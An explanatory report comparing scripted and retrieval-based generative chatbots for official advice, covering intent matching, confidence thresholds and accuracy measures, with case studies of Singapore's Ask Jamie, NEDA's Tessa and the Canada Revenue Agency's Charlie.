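# Scripted and Generative Chatbots for Official Advice

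## How scripted and generative chatbots produce an answer

A government chatbot is a program that answers the public's questions for an official body such as a tax office, a city or a court. People type a question or click through a menu, and the chatbot replies with a rule, a deadline or a link to a form. Most of these programs follow one of two designs. In a scripted chatbot, staff write and approve every answer in advance, and the software selects which one to display. In a generative chatbot, a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text) writes each answer after the question arrives. For the deployer, the body that offers the chatbot to the public under its own name, the practical difference is that no one on staff has read a generated answer before a citizen does.

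Writing about "AI in government" often doesn't distinguish between scripted and generative chatbots. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reviews highly cited research and finds that 41% of the papers drew conclusions broader than the system they had studied could support. It proposes five types of system, starting with those that follow rules programmers write by hand, because the types differ in how far an official can explain an output or take responsibility for it.

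The simplest scripted chatbot does not have to interpret language. USAGov, the US government's public information service, launched one in February 2019 for people who had run into a scam. USAGov's *Breaking into Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post about the launch, calls the chatbot "Sam". Staff interviewed 32 people about their experiences, then drew a flowchart of every response and every route between responses. Users followed that flowchart because the chatbot could not yet accept typed questions. In a little over a month, more than 4,000 people used it on three web pages, and 78% of them were able to ask their question and get an answer. The 78% does not measure whether the answers were right. When USAGov later watched nine people try the renamed "USAGov Chatbot", the testers found it very useful for learning where to report a scam and less useful for telling a real scam from a rumour.

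### Matching a question to an approved answer

When people can type freely, the software has to work out which prepared answer fits. Suppose a town collects a property tax and gives a discount to anyone who lives alone. A resident types, "I'm moving in with my partner next month. Do I need to tell you?"

Staff who set up a scripted chatbot list the intents, or categories of request, that it can recognise, such as "change my address" and "cancel the single-person discount". For each intent, they collect example phrasings ("I've moved house", "how do I update my address") and approve one fixed answer. When a question comes in, a classifier, which is a program that sorts text into categories, compares it with the examples and gives every intent a score. In Dialogflow, Google's tool for building chatbots, scores run from 0.0 (completely uncertain) to 1.0 (completely certain), according to Google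 Cloud's *Intent matching*.

Suppose "change my address" scores 0.62, "cancel the single-person discount" scores 0.21 and everything else scores less. The town has set a confidence threshold of 0.60, the score below which the chatbot declines to answer or asks the user to rephrase. The top score is above the threshold, so the resident reads: "You must give us your new address within 21 days of moving. Use this form." If the threshold were 0.65, the resident would see a fallback message instead. Google Cloud's *Default intents* gives a typical one: "I didn't get that. Can you say it again?"

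A confidence score of 0.62 does not mean that an answer has a 62% chance of being right. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, tested models that return a probability for each option. For one commercial model, Jev, the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged about 3 percentage points on a benchmark with 150 intents and about 25 points on a group of social-science tasks. Vendors' thresholds also differ. Google Cloud sets a default of 0.3 in one version of Dialogflow, while Oracle's *Tune Intent Resolution Before Publishing* recommends 0.70 or higher. Scores from different products are not on the same scale, so a deployer has to find its own threshold by testing.

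Raising the threshold trades wrong answers for unanswered questions. Here is how that might look for 100 questions that all fall within the town's remit (the numbers are invented):

| Threshold | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 76 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.60 | 69 | 6 | 25 |
| 0.80 | 49 | 1 | 50 |

Raising the minimum score from 0.40 to 0.80 removes 13 wrong answers but also 27 correct ones. How many correct answers are lost along with the wrong ones depends on how well the scores separate good matches from bad. In the 150-intent test, Jev could accept 93% of requests with an error rate of 5% among those accepted. Another model, Kev-9B, could accept only 61% at that error rate, although its first choice was right almost as often (85% of the time, against 91% for Jev).

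*Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration* (Cruz Degante, 2026) reports similar evidence from a working government service, the chatbot of the Mexican state of Tlaxcala, which matches each question to one of 1,143 official procedures. The test used 130 questions that these procedures covered and 70 that they did not. A basic version with no cut-off answered all 70 of the questions it should have declined. A version with better ranking and a single cut-off answered only 6 of them, but it also declined 38 of the 130 valid questions (29%).

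Asking users what they meant can soften this trade-off. When several intents pass the threshold, Oracle's software shows the user a list to choose from, and the full Tlaxcala system does something similar. With these menus and some rules specific to the portal, the Tlaxcala system turned away only 4 of the 130 valid questions. But in eight weeks of real use, 16 of the 30 people who were shown a menu gave up at that point.

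Scripted chatbots typically fail in three ways. The classifier can pick the wrong intent, so the resident gets an answer to a different question. The script can go out of date when the law changes and nobody rewrites it. Or the intent may be missing because nobody foresaw the question. *Hybrid AI for Responsive Multi-Turn Online Conversations with Novel Dynamic Routing* (Pattnayak, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows how much missing intents can matter. On questions to Oracle's customer support, fixed answers were right 93% of the time where staff had prepared one and 5% of the time where no intent existed. Generated answers were right 91% and 90% of the time, respectively. These are a vendor's results on its own data, and they count a fallback message as an error, so the 5% score reflects failures to answer more than false answers.

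The town's reply to the resident has a subtler fault. The new address must go on the form, and the deadline is correct, but the reply omits that the partner's discount ends on the day the resident moves in. Scripted and generative chatbots can both make a true statement misleading by leaving out a condition, threshold or exception.

### Composing an answer from official pages

Most generative chatbots for official advice use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software first finds relevant passages and a language model then writes an answer from them. In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) describe each step of a system they built on about 2,300 pages of Portugal's government portal. The town's chatbot could work in much the same way.

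Before anyone asks a question, software collects the town's web pages, strips out menus and footers, and splits the text into passages. Branco and colleagues split by paragraph, because longer pieces mix several topics and single sentences contain too little information. A second program then turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

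When the resident's question comes in, it gets an embedding too, and the software looks for the passages closest to it. This is searching by meaning. "Moving in with my partner" can land near a passage headed "Changes to who lives at your property" even though the two share hardly a word. Branco and colleagues run an ordinary keyword search alongside and give the two equal weight. Their system also checks scope at this stage, with the language model comparing the question with up to ten page titles to see whether it belongs to public services at all. (GOV.UK Chat, the subject of a later section, has a more elaborate router for this job.)

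The system then sends up to three of the best-matching documents to the language model, along with the question and a set of instructions. If this works, the resident reads something like: "Yes. Give us your new address within 21 days of moving. If your partner gets the single-person discount, they must cancel it from the day you move in." Each sentence links to its source page. This answer is grounded, meaning that the retrieved official text supports every claim in it. It is better than the scripted reply because it combines two pages that staff had never thought to combine.

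Retrieval helps. A language model graded the Portuguese system's answers from 0 to 5 for similarity to a reference answer, and the average was 4.14 with retrieval and 3.53 for the same model without it. Answers can still be wrong or incomplete. The search may return only the address page, so the answer omits the discount. It may return the wrong passage, perhaps one about students who share a flat. Even with the right passage, the model may hallucinate, which means presenting a false statement as fact, and write "30 days". *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a model can also cite a correctly retrieved fact incorrectly.

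Of these, improving the search seems to help most. In *TRACE*, Hasan, Cure and Sarkar (2026) put 1,000 synthetic questions about food pantries in Kansas to 16 language models. With plain text search, an average of 10.5% of answers recommended a pantry that was not in the official directory. When the search could filter by place and opening hours, the average fell to 2.1%. For the strongest model, GPT-5.5, the figure fell from 5.7% to 0.6%. The gain may be smaller for something like tax rules, because a page of rules is harder to filter this way than a directory with separate fields for town and hours.

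The final step is checking. A guardrail is an automatic check that blocks a question before generation or an answer after it. The one in Tlaxcala compares every sum of money in a generated answer with the official record and replaces the answer with a fixed template if any figure is missing from the record. It caught all 40 false figures that Cruz Degante planted. It would not catch a real figure attached to the wrong fee, and it does not check for omissions. Guardrails can also be too strict. The scope check in the Portuguese system refused 6% of the questions it should have answered.

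Outdated text is also a problem for RAG systems, because their answers are only as current as the pages they retrieve. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an Icelandic service about the European Union whose archive dated from 2011 to 2013. Reviewers marked sources as out of date in 6% of the answers from that archive.

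### From fixed menus to open generation

Many designs fall between scripted and generative chatbots. Chatbots can be sorted into five degrees of constraint by who writes their words and what selects them.

| Degree of constraint | Who or what writes the words | What determines the answer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed menus | Staff | The user's clicks | No branch for the problem |
| Approved answers chosen by a classifier | Staff | Scores against example phrasings | Wrong or missing intent |
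| Approved answers chosen by a language model | Staff | The model's choice from a list of intents | Wrong or missing intent |
| Answers generated from official pages | A language model | The passages retrieved | Wrong passage, omission, hallucination |
| Open generation | A language model | Its training and often a web search | The same, plus unreliable sources |

A chatbot can use a language model and still be scripted. If the model can only return the label of an intent, it may return the wrong one, but it cannot make up a deadline. A language model is not necessarily more accurate at this task than a smaller classifier. On the 150 intents that Rafe and Das used, the best language model picked the right one 94% of the time with no training on the task, while a far smaller classifier trained on labelled examples reached 95%. Some other language models stayed below 80%. *Intent Detection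 in the Age of LLMs* (2024) reports that a language model's ability to detect that no intent fits depends heavily on the number of intents and how broad each one is.

Free composition is no longer clearly separate from RAG, because it often involves retrieval too. *CIVI* (2026), a benchmark of civic questions, observes that people get this information from general-purpose assistants that search the web as they answer. No public body chose the pages these assistants retrieve, and instructing the model to use certain sites is a weak substitute for choosing them. When Einarsson and colleagues listed trusted websites in the instructions, the share of citations that went to those sites rose only from 12% to 21%. Reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web-search answers they read.

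Some designs fall between the rows of the table. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a classifier handles clear requests and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) has the model reuse the wording of the source text as far as possible, which puts it somewhere between approved answers and free composition. Pattnayak and colleagues' system shows an approved answer when confidence is above 0.85, uses RAG at 0.5 or below, and has a language model blend the two in between. The blended answers deserve some suspicion in official use, because nobody has approved the model's rewording.

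"Constrained" and "free" are therefore the ends of a range, and a single chatbot can answer some questions more freely than others. In Cruz Degante's count of 380 real exchanges in Tlaxcala, fixed templates handled 262 directly, 78 ended in a clarifying menu or a refusal, and a language model wrote the reply in the other 40. Auditors found no invented fees in those 40 replies, but with so small a sample, the true rate could be almost 9%.

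### Accuracy, completeness and answer rate

Comparing chatbot designs requires more than one measure. Accuracy is the share of given answers that assessors judge correct, and it must be reported with the standard they used. Answer rate is the share of in-scope questions that the chatbot answers, and its coverage gap is the set of in-scope questions it cannot answer. An answer is complete if it contains every condition, threshold and exception that the person needs.

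Accuracy means little without the answer rate, because a chatbot can become more accurate by answering fewer questions. In the invented table of thresholds, accuracy is 84% at 0.40, 92% at 0.60 and 98% at 0.80. A town that published only the 98% figure would appear to run an excellent service, even though half of its residents' questions went unanswered.

The Icelandic study shows the same effect in real data. Five reviewers, all social-science students with a background in European affairs, scored answers to 287 test questions. One version of the service used RAG over its own archive and the other searched the web. Across all evaluations the reviewers judged 71% of the archive version's answers factually accurate, against 81% for web search, which looks like a clear win for the web. But the archive version had answered the question only 48.5% of the time, compared with 91.5%, and a refusal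 tended to lose the mark for accuracy as well. Among answers that did address the question, accuracy was 89% for the archive and 85% for the web, a difference that could easily be chance. (The two groups contain different questions, so even this comparison is rough.)

That is about 43 accurate and 5 inaccurate answers per 100 evaluations from the archive, and about 78 accurate and 14 inaccurate from the web. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer, which a later section discusses.

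Results also depend on how answers are judged. Branco and colleagues used a language model's rating of similarity, Pattnayak and colleagues accepted a generated answer at 90% similarity to a reference text, and the Icelandic reviewers ticked yes or no for factual accuracy, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The town's scripted reply about the new address would pass the Icelandic test because everything in it is true, even though the partner who relied on it could end up with a bill. It would probably do badly against a reference text that mentions the discount.

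## Two health chatbots built on approved answers: Ask Jamie and Tessa

Ask Jamie was the chatbot on dozens of Singapore's government websites. Tessa was a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered to people at risk of an eating disorder. Both began as scripted chatbots, and their deployers switched them off because of health advice they gave. Ask Jamie displayed an approved answer that did not fit the question. Tessa gave out dieting tips after its vendor added a feature that generates answers. NEDA says it did not know about the change.

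### Safe-sex advice for a COVID-19 question

Singapore's government created Ask Jamie in 2014, and by October 2021 it was on 70 agency websites. Each agency's version covered that agency's subjects. Early that month, screenshots from the Ministry of Health's version circulated online. Malay Mail (2021), in a story from the Singapore news outlet TODAY, describes two exchanges. One person typed, "My daughter tested Covid positive. What should I do". The chatbot advised practising safe sex, by using condoms or abstaining, "for at least the whole duration of your female partner's pregnancy". When someone asked where to get an antigen rapid test, a quick test for COVID-19, the chatbot explained where to get the polio vaccine.

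The ministry called the replies "misaligned". On 4 October it disabled the chatbot on its own site for a "thorough system check" and pointed people to the government's COVID-19 website. Ask Jamie stayed in service at the other agencies.

The ministry's reply to TODAY did not name a technical cause, but a wrong intent match would explain both exchanges. Each answer is coherent health advice that seems to have been written for a different question. The line about pregnancy reads like advice for men who may have caught Zika, a virus that can spread through sex and harm a fetus. Suppose the ministry had prepared an answer to "I tested positive for Zika. What should I do?" The question about the daughter shares nearly all its words with that one. A classifier that gave too much weight to "tested positive" and too little to "Covid" would pick the Zika answer, perhaps with a high score. This is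 a reconstruction, and other faults are possible. For example, the screenshots would look the same if someone had accidentally attached answers to the wrong intents in the database.

Either way, reading the approved answers would not have revealed the problem, which was that the chatbot matched a question with the wrong answer. A doctor would have been right to approve the safe-sex text, because it is sensible advice for the people it was written for. A ministry with 500 approved answers can have someone read them all, but the chatbot might give any of them in response to any question, and nobody can list in advance everything the public will type. The only ways to find bad matches are to test the chatbot with realistic questions and to read what it told real users.

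Hardly anyone would have acted on the safe-sex advice, and Malay Mail describes the public as mostly confused and amused, but a parent with a sick child still got no help. A mismatch that sounds plausible could do more damage. The *Admin Console Guide*, a 2023 manual from Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) for the staff who run government chatbots, includes an example that it presents as a successful match. A user asks, "I'm in Singapore for 100 days, am I a tax resident?" The software matches this to a prepared question about foreigners who stay for less than 183 days and answers that they count as non-residents. But the user never mentioned being a foreigner. A citizen home for 100 days could get the same reply and would have to notice the word "foreigner" to realise that it didn't apply to them.

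### Singapore's later chatbots

GovTech was already replacing the technology behind Ask Jamie by 2023, though apparently not because of the safe-sex screenshots. In *Is it time to say goodbye to 'Ask Jamie'?*, Hirdaramani interviewed Daniel Chong, the product manager in charge, whose team had started looking at language models in June 2022 and sped up its plans when ChatGPT's launch made agencies eager to try them. At the time of the interview, 21 of 88 government chatbots had moved to language models on GovTech's new platform, the Virtual Intelligent Chat Assistant (VICA).

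These chatbots were still scripted. Under the old system, staff had to write 10 to 15 versions of each question. On VICA, an OpenAI model turned both the user's question and the prepared questions into embeddings, and the software returned the answer to the closest match. Agencies no longer had to supply so many phrasings, but they still wrote the answers. Users could still get the wrong answer if the software matched their question to the wrong prepared one.

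GovTech acknowledges in its manual that a question the software counts as "matched" may have matched the wrong intent. It therefore advises staff to read matched questions, starting with those with the lowest confidence scores. This is a reasonable use of limited time, but it will tend to miss wrong matches with high confidence scores. It also finds an error only after someone has received the wrong answer.

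VICA has since moved further towards generated answers. According to GovTech's *Virtual Intelligent Chat Assistant (VICA)*, the platform now hosts more than 100 chatbots for over 60 agencies and averages more than 800,000 queries a month. About a fifth of the chatbots are for government staff. The newest version combines fixed and generated answers. Agencies choose the model's sources, write its instructions, and can override its output with their own preferred answers. GovTech's *Knowledge Bases* describes one such chatbot, AlphabotSG, which either picks a high-confidence answer from a linked agency or composes its own.

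The override is useful where exact wording matters, such as for a dosage or a legal deadline. But the software presumably has to match a question to the preferred answer before showing it, so a wrong match is still possible.

Singapore is also testing Chat.Gov.SG, a chatbot for the whole government. CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026) reported the beta test on 21 August 2026. Two government bodies and a ministry built the chatbot with OpenAI, according to the Public Service Division's *Transforming how we work as One Public Service*. It is for people who do not know which agency handles their problem. It generates answers by summarising official websites and content from SupportGoWhere, a government site about financial and social support.

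SupportGoWhere's *About Chat.Gov.SG (Beta)* explains that the chatbot does not assess eligibility, make decisions or submit applications. Users should not enter personal or sensitive information, and translations may be inexact because official terms do not always have exact equivalents in other languages. GovTech and the Public Service Division told CNA that the chatbot does not replace helplines or the officers who deal with the public.

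The rule about eligibility may be hard to keep in practice. SupportGoWhere also promises that the chatbot will point people to relevant support "based on your circumstances". Someone who describes losing a job and then reads about a particular grant may well conclude they qualify. A summary can easily leave out the conditions that decide this, as with the discount in the invented town's reply about a change of address. SupportGoWhere tells users to confirm with the agency, but its page gives no figure for how often the chatbot's answers are accurate or complete.

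### Tessa's script and its trial

NEDA is a charity, not a public body, but like Singapore's health ministry it deployed a chatbot under its own name that ran on someone else's software. NEDA had funded the researchers who built Tessa, whose leaders included Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis. The software belonged to X2AI, a private company later renamed Cass.

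*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how Tessa led users through an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as media images, exercise and bingeing. The programme was for women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder who did not already have one. The researchers wrote the conversations in advance, adapting them from an older online course.

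Between September 2019 and May 2020, 2,409 people sent Tessa 52,129 messages, and the team read the transcripts to find replies that had gone wrong, some of which were alarming. When Tessa asked one user for a small healthy-eating goal, the user wrote, "Don't eat." The scripted reply praised the user for "doing this hard work". Another user wrote that they had felt best about their body when they were underweight and could see their bones. Tessa called it "awesome" that they could recognise a moment of confidence.

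This is close to what happened with Ask Jamie. The congratulations were harmless in themselves, and the writers had expected them to follow a sensible goal. The fix was mostly to make the replies blander. After the update, Tessa thanked the user for taking the time to think about the question. This reply no longer praised not eating, but it did not respond to it either. Chan and colleagues reviewed 26,305 lines of user comments from 10 March 2020 onwards and found only a few minor errors. That is encouraging, although the reviewers used their own judgement of what counted as a problem and did not measure how well they agreed.

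The same group reported a randomised trial in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021). The trial enrolled 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder and followed them for six months. According to MDedge, a medical news site, 352 used the chatbot and 348 went on a waiting list, and the women's average age was 21.

Concerns about weight and shape fell more in the chatbot group than in the other group. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation at both three and six months, a small effect by the usual convention. The odds of not having developed an eating disorder at six months were about twice as high with the chatbot (odds ratio 2.13, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). Tessa made no difference to depression, anxiety or how far women had taken on the idea that thin is better. Overall symptoms improved at three months but not at six.

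That is respectable evidence for a cheap, automated programme. But the trial compared Tessa with a waiting list, so it shows only that Tessa was better than nothing for these women over six months, not how it would compare with a person on a helpline.

*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* disputes that this version was scripted. It argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based because it included a proprietary AI algorithm, and it cites Tessa's inappropriate replies as evidence. Chan and colleagues themselves call Tessa a "hybrid", since software classified users' messages as positive or negative and checked them for signs of suicidal thinking. Both descriptions are fair, but the bad replies are weak evidence. One of them, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!", went to a user who had just written that they hated their appearance and had no friends. Chan and colleagues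 attribute that reply to a standard positive response, and they used the algorithm as part of the fix. AI helped select Tessa's words but did not write them, which is what matters for safety.

### Dieting tips from the upgraded Tessa

Tessa became available on NEDA's website in February 2022. In March 2023 NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the helpline, which had run for more than 20 years, and rely more on automated help, including Tessa. NEDA later said that these were separate decisions and that its announcement had confused people. When the closure became public in May, Tessa attracted much more attention.

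Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) describes what happened when Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in the field who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders and got a list of ideas that included "healthy eating habits". When she asked for more detail, Tessa told her that she could lose 1 to 2 pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, and should aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Another tester, Jamie Drago, showed Daily Dot a screenshot in which Tessa suggested cutting 500 to 750 calories a day. On 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent in her screenshots, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down.

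At first it was unclear what kind of chatbot had written this. When a reporter asked Michiel Rauws, the chief executive of Cass, whether the company had added AI to Tessa, he said that Cass used AI to understand what people typed and that some of its chatbots could generate text. He did not say whether Tessa was one of them, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI failures. Rauws later told Michigan Public's reporter that a 2022 "systems upgrade" had included an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI.

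In a second story in the AI Incident Database, Rauws also defended the feature, saying that it performed well in most cases, drew only on authoritative sources and attached disclaimers to generated answers. Tessa had advised seeing a healthcare provider about weight loss, and Cass could fix reported errors in under an hour.

These safeguards do not address the main problem. Maxwell said the advice might sound harmless to most listeners, and it probably resembles what many reputable health websites tell people who want to lose weight. If so, Tessa's answer could have been fully grounded and still dangerous for the user. A calorie target can worsen an eating disorder even with a disclaimer. As with the safe-sex advice, a fact-checker who saw only the text might have approved it. A fast repair also depends on someone noticing and reporting the error, and people with an active eating disorder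 may be the least likely to object to a diet plan.

### Where NEDA and the vendor disagreed

NEDA and Cass both apologised, but they gave different accounts of how Tessa had changed. Michigan Public reports three disputes.

| Subject | NEDA or Tessa's designers | Cass |
|---|---|---|
| The generative feature | Cass never told NEDA, which would not have approved it | The change was part of NEDA's contract |
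| Advice in October 2022 to choose "healthy" snacks over chips | Fitzsimmons-Craft's team did not write it, and it was not in their program | It was prewritten text and had nothing to do with generative AI |
| An unsuitable generated answer in early 2023 | NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, does not know which incident Rauws means | NEDA reported it, and Cass dealt with it right away |

Both accounts of the contract could be true. Software contracts often allow upgrades in general terms, and a customer can agree to those terms without knowing that one upgrade will let a chatbot write its own answers. Michigan Public does not quote the contract, so its readers cannot tell what NEDA signed.

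The dispute over snacks may be the most revealing. If Rauws is right, Tessa was displaying scripted health advice that its designers did not recognise, because someone had changed the script or connected it to other text on the platform without their knowledge. In that case, NEDA had lost track of what its chatbot could say before anyone complained about generated answers.

The early-2023 incident may have given NEDA some warning, but Rauws would not give details, citing user privacy. Even if NEDA reported a bad answer, it may not have known that a model had generated it, because a scripted chatbot can give bad answers too. NEDA said at the time that it believed Tessa was still the original closed system.

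According to the first story in the AI Incident Database, 5,200 people had used Tessa before that weekend in May without complaints to NEDA. That is hard to reconcile with the snack advice, which the head of another eating-disorder organisation had reported in October 2022 and which then disappeared from Tessa. Even a true absence of complaints would be weak evidence of safety, because users may not recognise harmful advice.

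### Which version the trial tested

Change control means deciding in advance who must approve a change to a system and which tests to repeat before the change goes live. Tessa shows why a deployer needs it even when good evidence supports the original product. The trial tested a closed set of replies. Once Cass had switched on generation, users could receive text that no trial participant had seen, and NEDA could not judge from the trial's results whether that text was safe. Futurism's *We were not consulted about that, and we did not authorize that* reports NEDA's account that Cass had updated all of its products with generative AI, so Tessa changed with the rest of the platform.

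The audience had also changed. The researchers had designed the programme for young women without an eating disorder, and used their recruitment survey to screen out people who had one. On NEDA's public website, anyone could talk to Tessa, including people who were already ill. Giving them even the original scripted version would have gone beyond the evidence for it, and further still if they used it in place of a helpline.

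Running a six-month trial after every edit would be impractical, but even small changes need some checking. In January 2020 the researchers sent a reminder to users who had not entered an ID number, and afterwards some people found that they could not unsubscribe. Chan and colleagues recommend recording all changes and continuing to read transcripts after a chatbot is finished, since a later change may introduce new faults. Their reading took no more than 60 hours over six months, not counting meetings and repairs.

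Before a chatbot switches from scripted to generated answers, the deployer would, at a minimum, need to agree to the change and have specialists test the new version with difficult questions. For an eating-disorder chatbot, those tests should start with requests for weight-loss advice. Maxwell got Tessa to produce a calorie target in a short conversation that began with an ordinary question about support, so a modest test would very likely have exposed the problem. The deployer would also need a new trial to keep claiming that the chatbot prevents eating disorders.

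Fitzsimmons-Craft told Michigan Public that AI was not ready for this group of patients, but her team had not ruled out a more flexible Tessa. Chan and colleagues suggest that if the scripted version proved effective, its conversations could help train an AI-driven one. The objection to Cass's switch is that it reached vulnerable people without the checks the team had applied to the original.

Singapore's public bodies face a similar question because many of them share one platform. According to GovTech's instructions for new users, its staff check a new chatbot's intents, example phrasings and responses before launch, and the VICA team provides enhancements to agencies afterwards. A single update could therefore change dozens of official chatbots at once, and each agency would need to know about it in time to repeat its own tests.

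In July 2026 Singapore also introduced voluntary transparency guidelines for generative chatbots. Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026) describes the main proposal, a short public notice about what a chatbot can and cannot do, which the responsible minister compared to the label on a medicine. Providers should update the notice after any significant change to the chatbot's capabilities, risks or safety policies. The Health Promotion Board is among the agencies that plan to refer to the guidelines for their own chatbots. With a card like this, users might have known that some of Tessa's answers were generated, but only if NEDA had known it too.

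## Canada: from the scripted tax chatbot Charlie to generated answers

The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects federal taxes and pays out many benefits, launched a scripted chatbot called Charlie in February 2020. In October 2025 Canada's Auditor General, who audits the government for Parliament, reported that Charlie had correctly answered only two of six test questions, while public AI tools had answered five. This is probably the strongest case against scripted chatbots, because Charlie seems to have done worse than publicly available tools despite years of funding and millions of users. But six questions is a very small test, and the agency has published little about whether the generative chatbot that replaced Charlie is any better.

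### Charlie's cost and use

Charlie appeared on 13 of the agency's web pages and answered general questions about taxes, but it had no access to anyone's tax account. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), a Canadian Press story, describes Charlie as rule-based and contrasts it with generative AI.

Charlie has cost more than C$18 million to develop and run since the 2018–19 financial year, including C$13.67 million for salaries and C$3.21 million for IT consultants. Nardi (2025) reports these figures in *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot*, using documents that the government gave to Parliament. In nearly six years, people started more than 7 million conversations with Charlie and asked more than 18 million questions, so each question cost about C$1. That may well be good value compared with a phone call if the answers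 were right.

The agency told Parliament that the chatbot's measured "accuracy threshold" was 70% for a period. Nardi takes this to mean that 30% of the answers the agency's testers received were inaccurate. That reading is reasonable, but "threshold" is an odd word for a test result, and the agency could also have meant a target or Charlie's confidence threshold.

### The Auditor General's six questions

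*Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), an audit by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, is mostly about the agency's phone service but includes two paragraphs on a test of Charlie. The auditors put six questions to Charlie and to public AI tools, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. They noted that Charlie's replies tended to be brief and gave little context. The audit does not list the questions, name the public tools or explain how several tools received one shared score of five out of six.

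Six questions are too few to establish much about accuracy. If Charlie and the public tools were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 24% of the time, according to a two-sided Fisher's exact test. A test that compares the answers question by question is arguably more suitable, because both sides answered the same questions, and it gives a figure of at least 25%. The 95% confidence interval for Charlie's accuracy runs from about 4% to 78%, which includes the agency's 70%.

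Another Canadian test of a public tool had a much worse result. The team behind AI Answers, a federal chatbot discussed below, put a standard set of common questions to ChatGPT and found it about 56% accurate, according to a talk in the Canada School of Public Service's *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026). The speakers did not name the version of ChatGPT, and newer models may do much better. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a tool that is right 56% of the time would get at least five questions right in about 18% of six-question tests.

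The choice of questions also counted against Charlie. At a parliamentary hearing, one MP asked how a specialised government tool could do worse than publicly available ones. Auditor General Karen Hogan replied that Charlie contained only general information about personal income tax, so it had trouble with business questions (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*). At least two of the six questions were therefore outside the material staff had prepared. If Charlie had nothing on benefits either, the number was four, and its two correct answers could have been the two on individual tax. The audit gives no scores by subject, so this is only a possibility.

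The audit records that four of Charlie's answers were not accurate, which could mean that it gave a false deadline, an approved answer to a different question or a request to rephrase. The difference matters because a false answer may lead a taxpayer to file an incorrect return, while a taxpayer who gets no answer can look elsewhere. Nardi's article describes all four failures as wrong answers, which goes further than the audit does.

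The test is therefore stronger evidence of gaps in Charlie's coverage than of errors in its prepared answers. Those gaps are still a serious criticism of the scripted design, because staff must write and update the answers for every topic the chatbot covers. In 2024–25 the agency administered 211 benefit programmes and services on top of the tax system. After more than five years and C$18 million, Charlie still had no useful content on business taxes.

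It is not certain which version of the chatbot the auditors tested. The agency had a generative beta in use by April 2025. The auditors made their phone calls between February and May of that year but did not date their chatbot test. The chatbot's brief replies and missing business content fit the scripted Charlie best. If the auditors did reach the beta, their result would be evidence against a generative chatbot.

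### Human agents as the comparison

Charlie's score looks less unusual beside the results for the agency's phone staff. The auditors made 167 calls and asked questions that did not depend on anyone's account. They also assessed 153 recordings of real calls, 51 for each subject. The table shows the share of responses that were accurate, then the share that were complete.

| Subject | Auditors' test calls | General questions in recorded calls | Account questions in recorded calls |
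|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% / 17% | 50% / 38% | 93% / 86% |
| Benefits | 56% / 33% | 89% / 89% | 98% / 90% |
| Business taxes | 54% / 31% | 80% / 80% | 71% / 61% |

At the rates in the first column, someone who phoned with two questions on each subject could expect two or three accurate answers out of six, and Charlie gave two. The comparison is rough, because the chatbot's questions may have been easier or harder than those the agents were asked, but it gives no reason to think that Charlie was much worse than the agents.

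Chatbots should be compared with human staff, because people who can't use a chatbot still need to get their answer somewhere. A chatbot that is right 70% of the time would be a poor substitute for agents who are right 95% of the time, but a large improvement on agents who are right 17% of the time. The comparison should also include how easily people can reach an agent. In 2024–25 the agency received more than 32 million calls, and only about 10 million reached an agent, after an average wait of 31 minutes. Many of the other calls were probably repeat attempts, so the share of people who eventually got through was likely higher than the share of calls that did.

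Phone agents can also answer questions about a caller's own account, which Charlie could not. These questions make up about 80% of the calls that agents answer, and agents' accuracy on them was above 90% for individual taxes and benefits. A chatbot limited to general information is an alternative to agents only for the other 20% of calls, where the audit found agents least accurate.

Wayne Long, the secretary of state responsible for the agency, objected that 167 calls were too small a sample. According to Medicine Hat News (2025), he told MPs that the agency checks 100,000 calls a year and finds accuracy of "basically" 90%. Agency head Bob Hamilton also called the sample small but accepted the findings, according to the French record of the hearing (Comité permanent des comptes publics, *Témoignages*, 2025).

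Sample size is a good objection to the test of Charlie but a weak one to the auditors' calls to agents, because a few dozen calls are enough to distinguish 17% accuracy from 90%. A better objection is that the auditors may have asked unusually hard questions, or asked many agents the same few questions. When real callers asked general questions about individual tax, agents were accurate 50% of the time. That figure probably comes from only about ten recordings, because about a fifth of calls are general, but it is still far below 90%.

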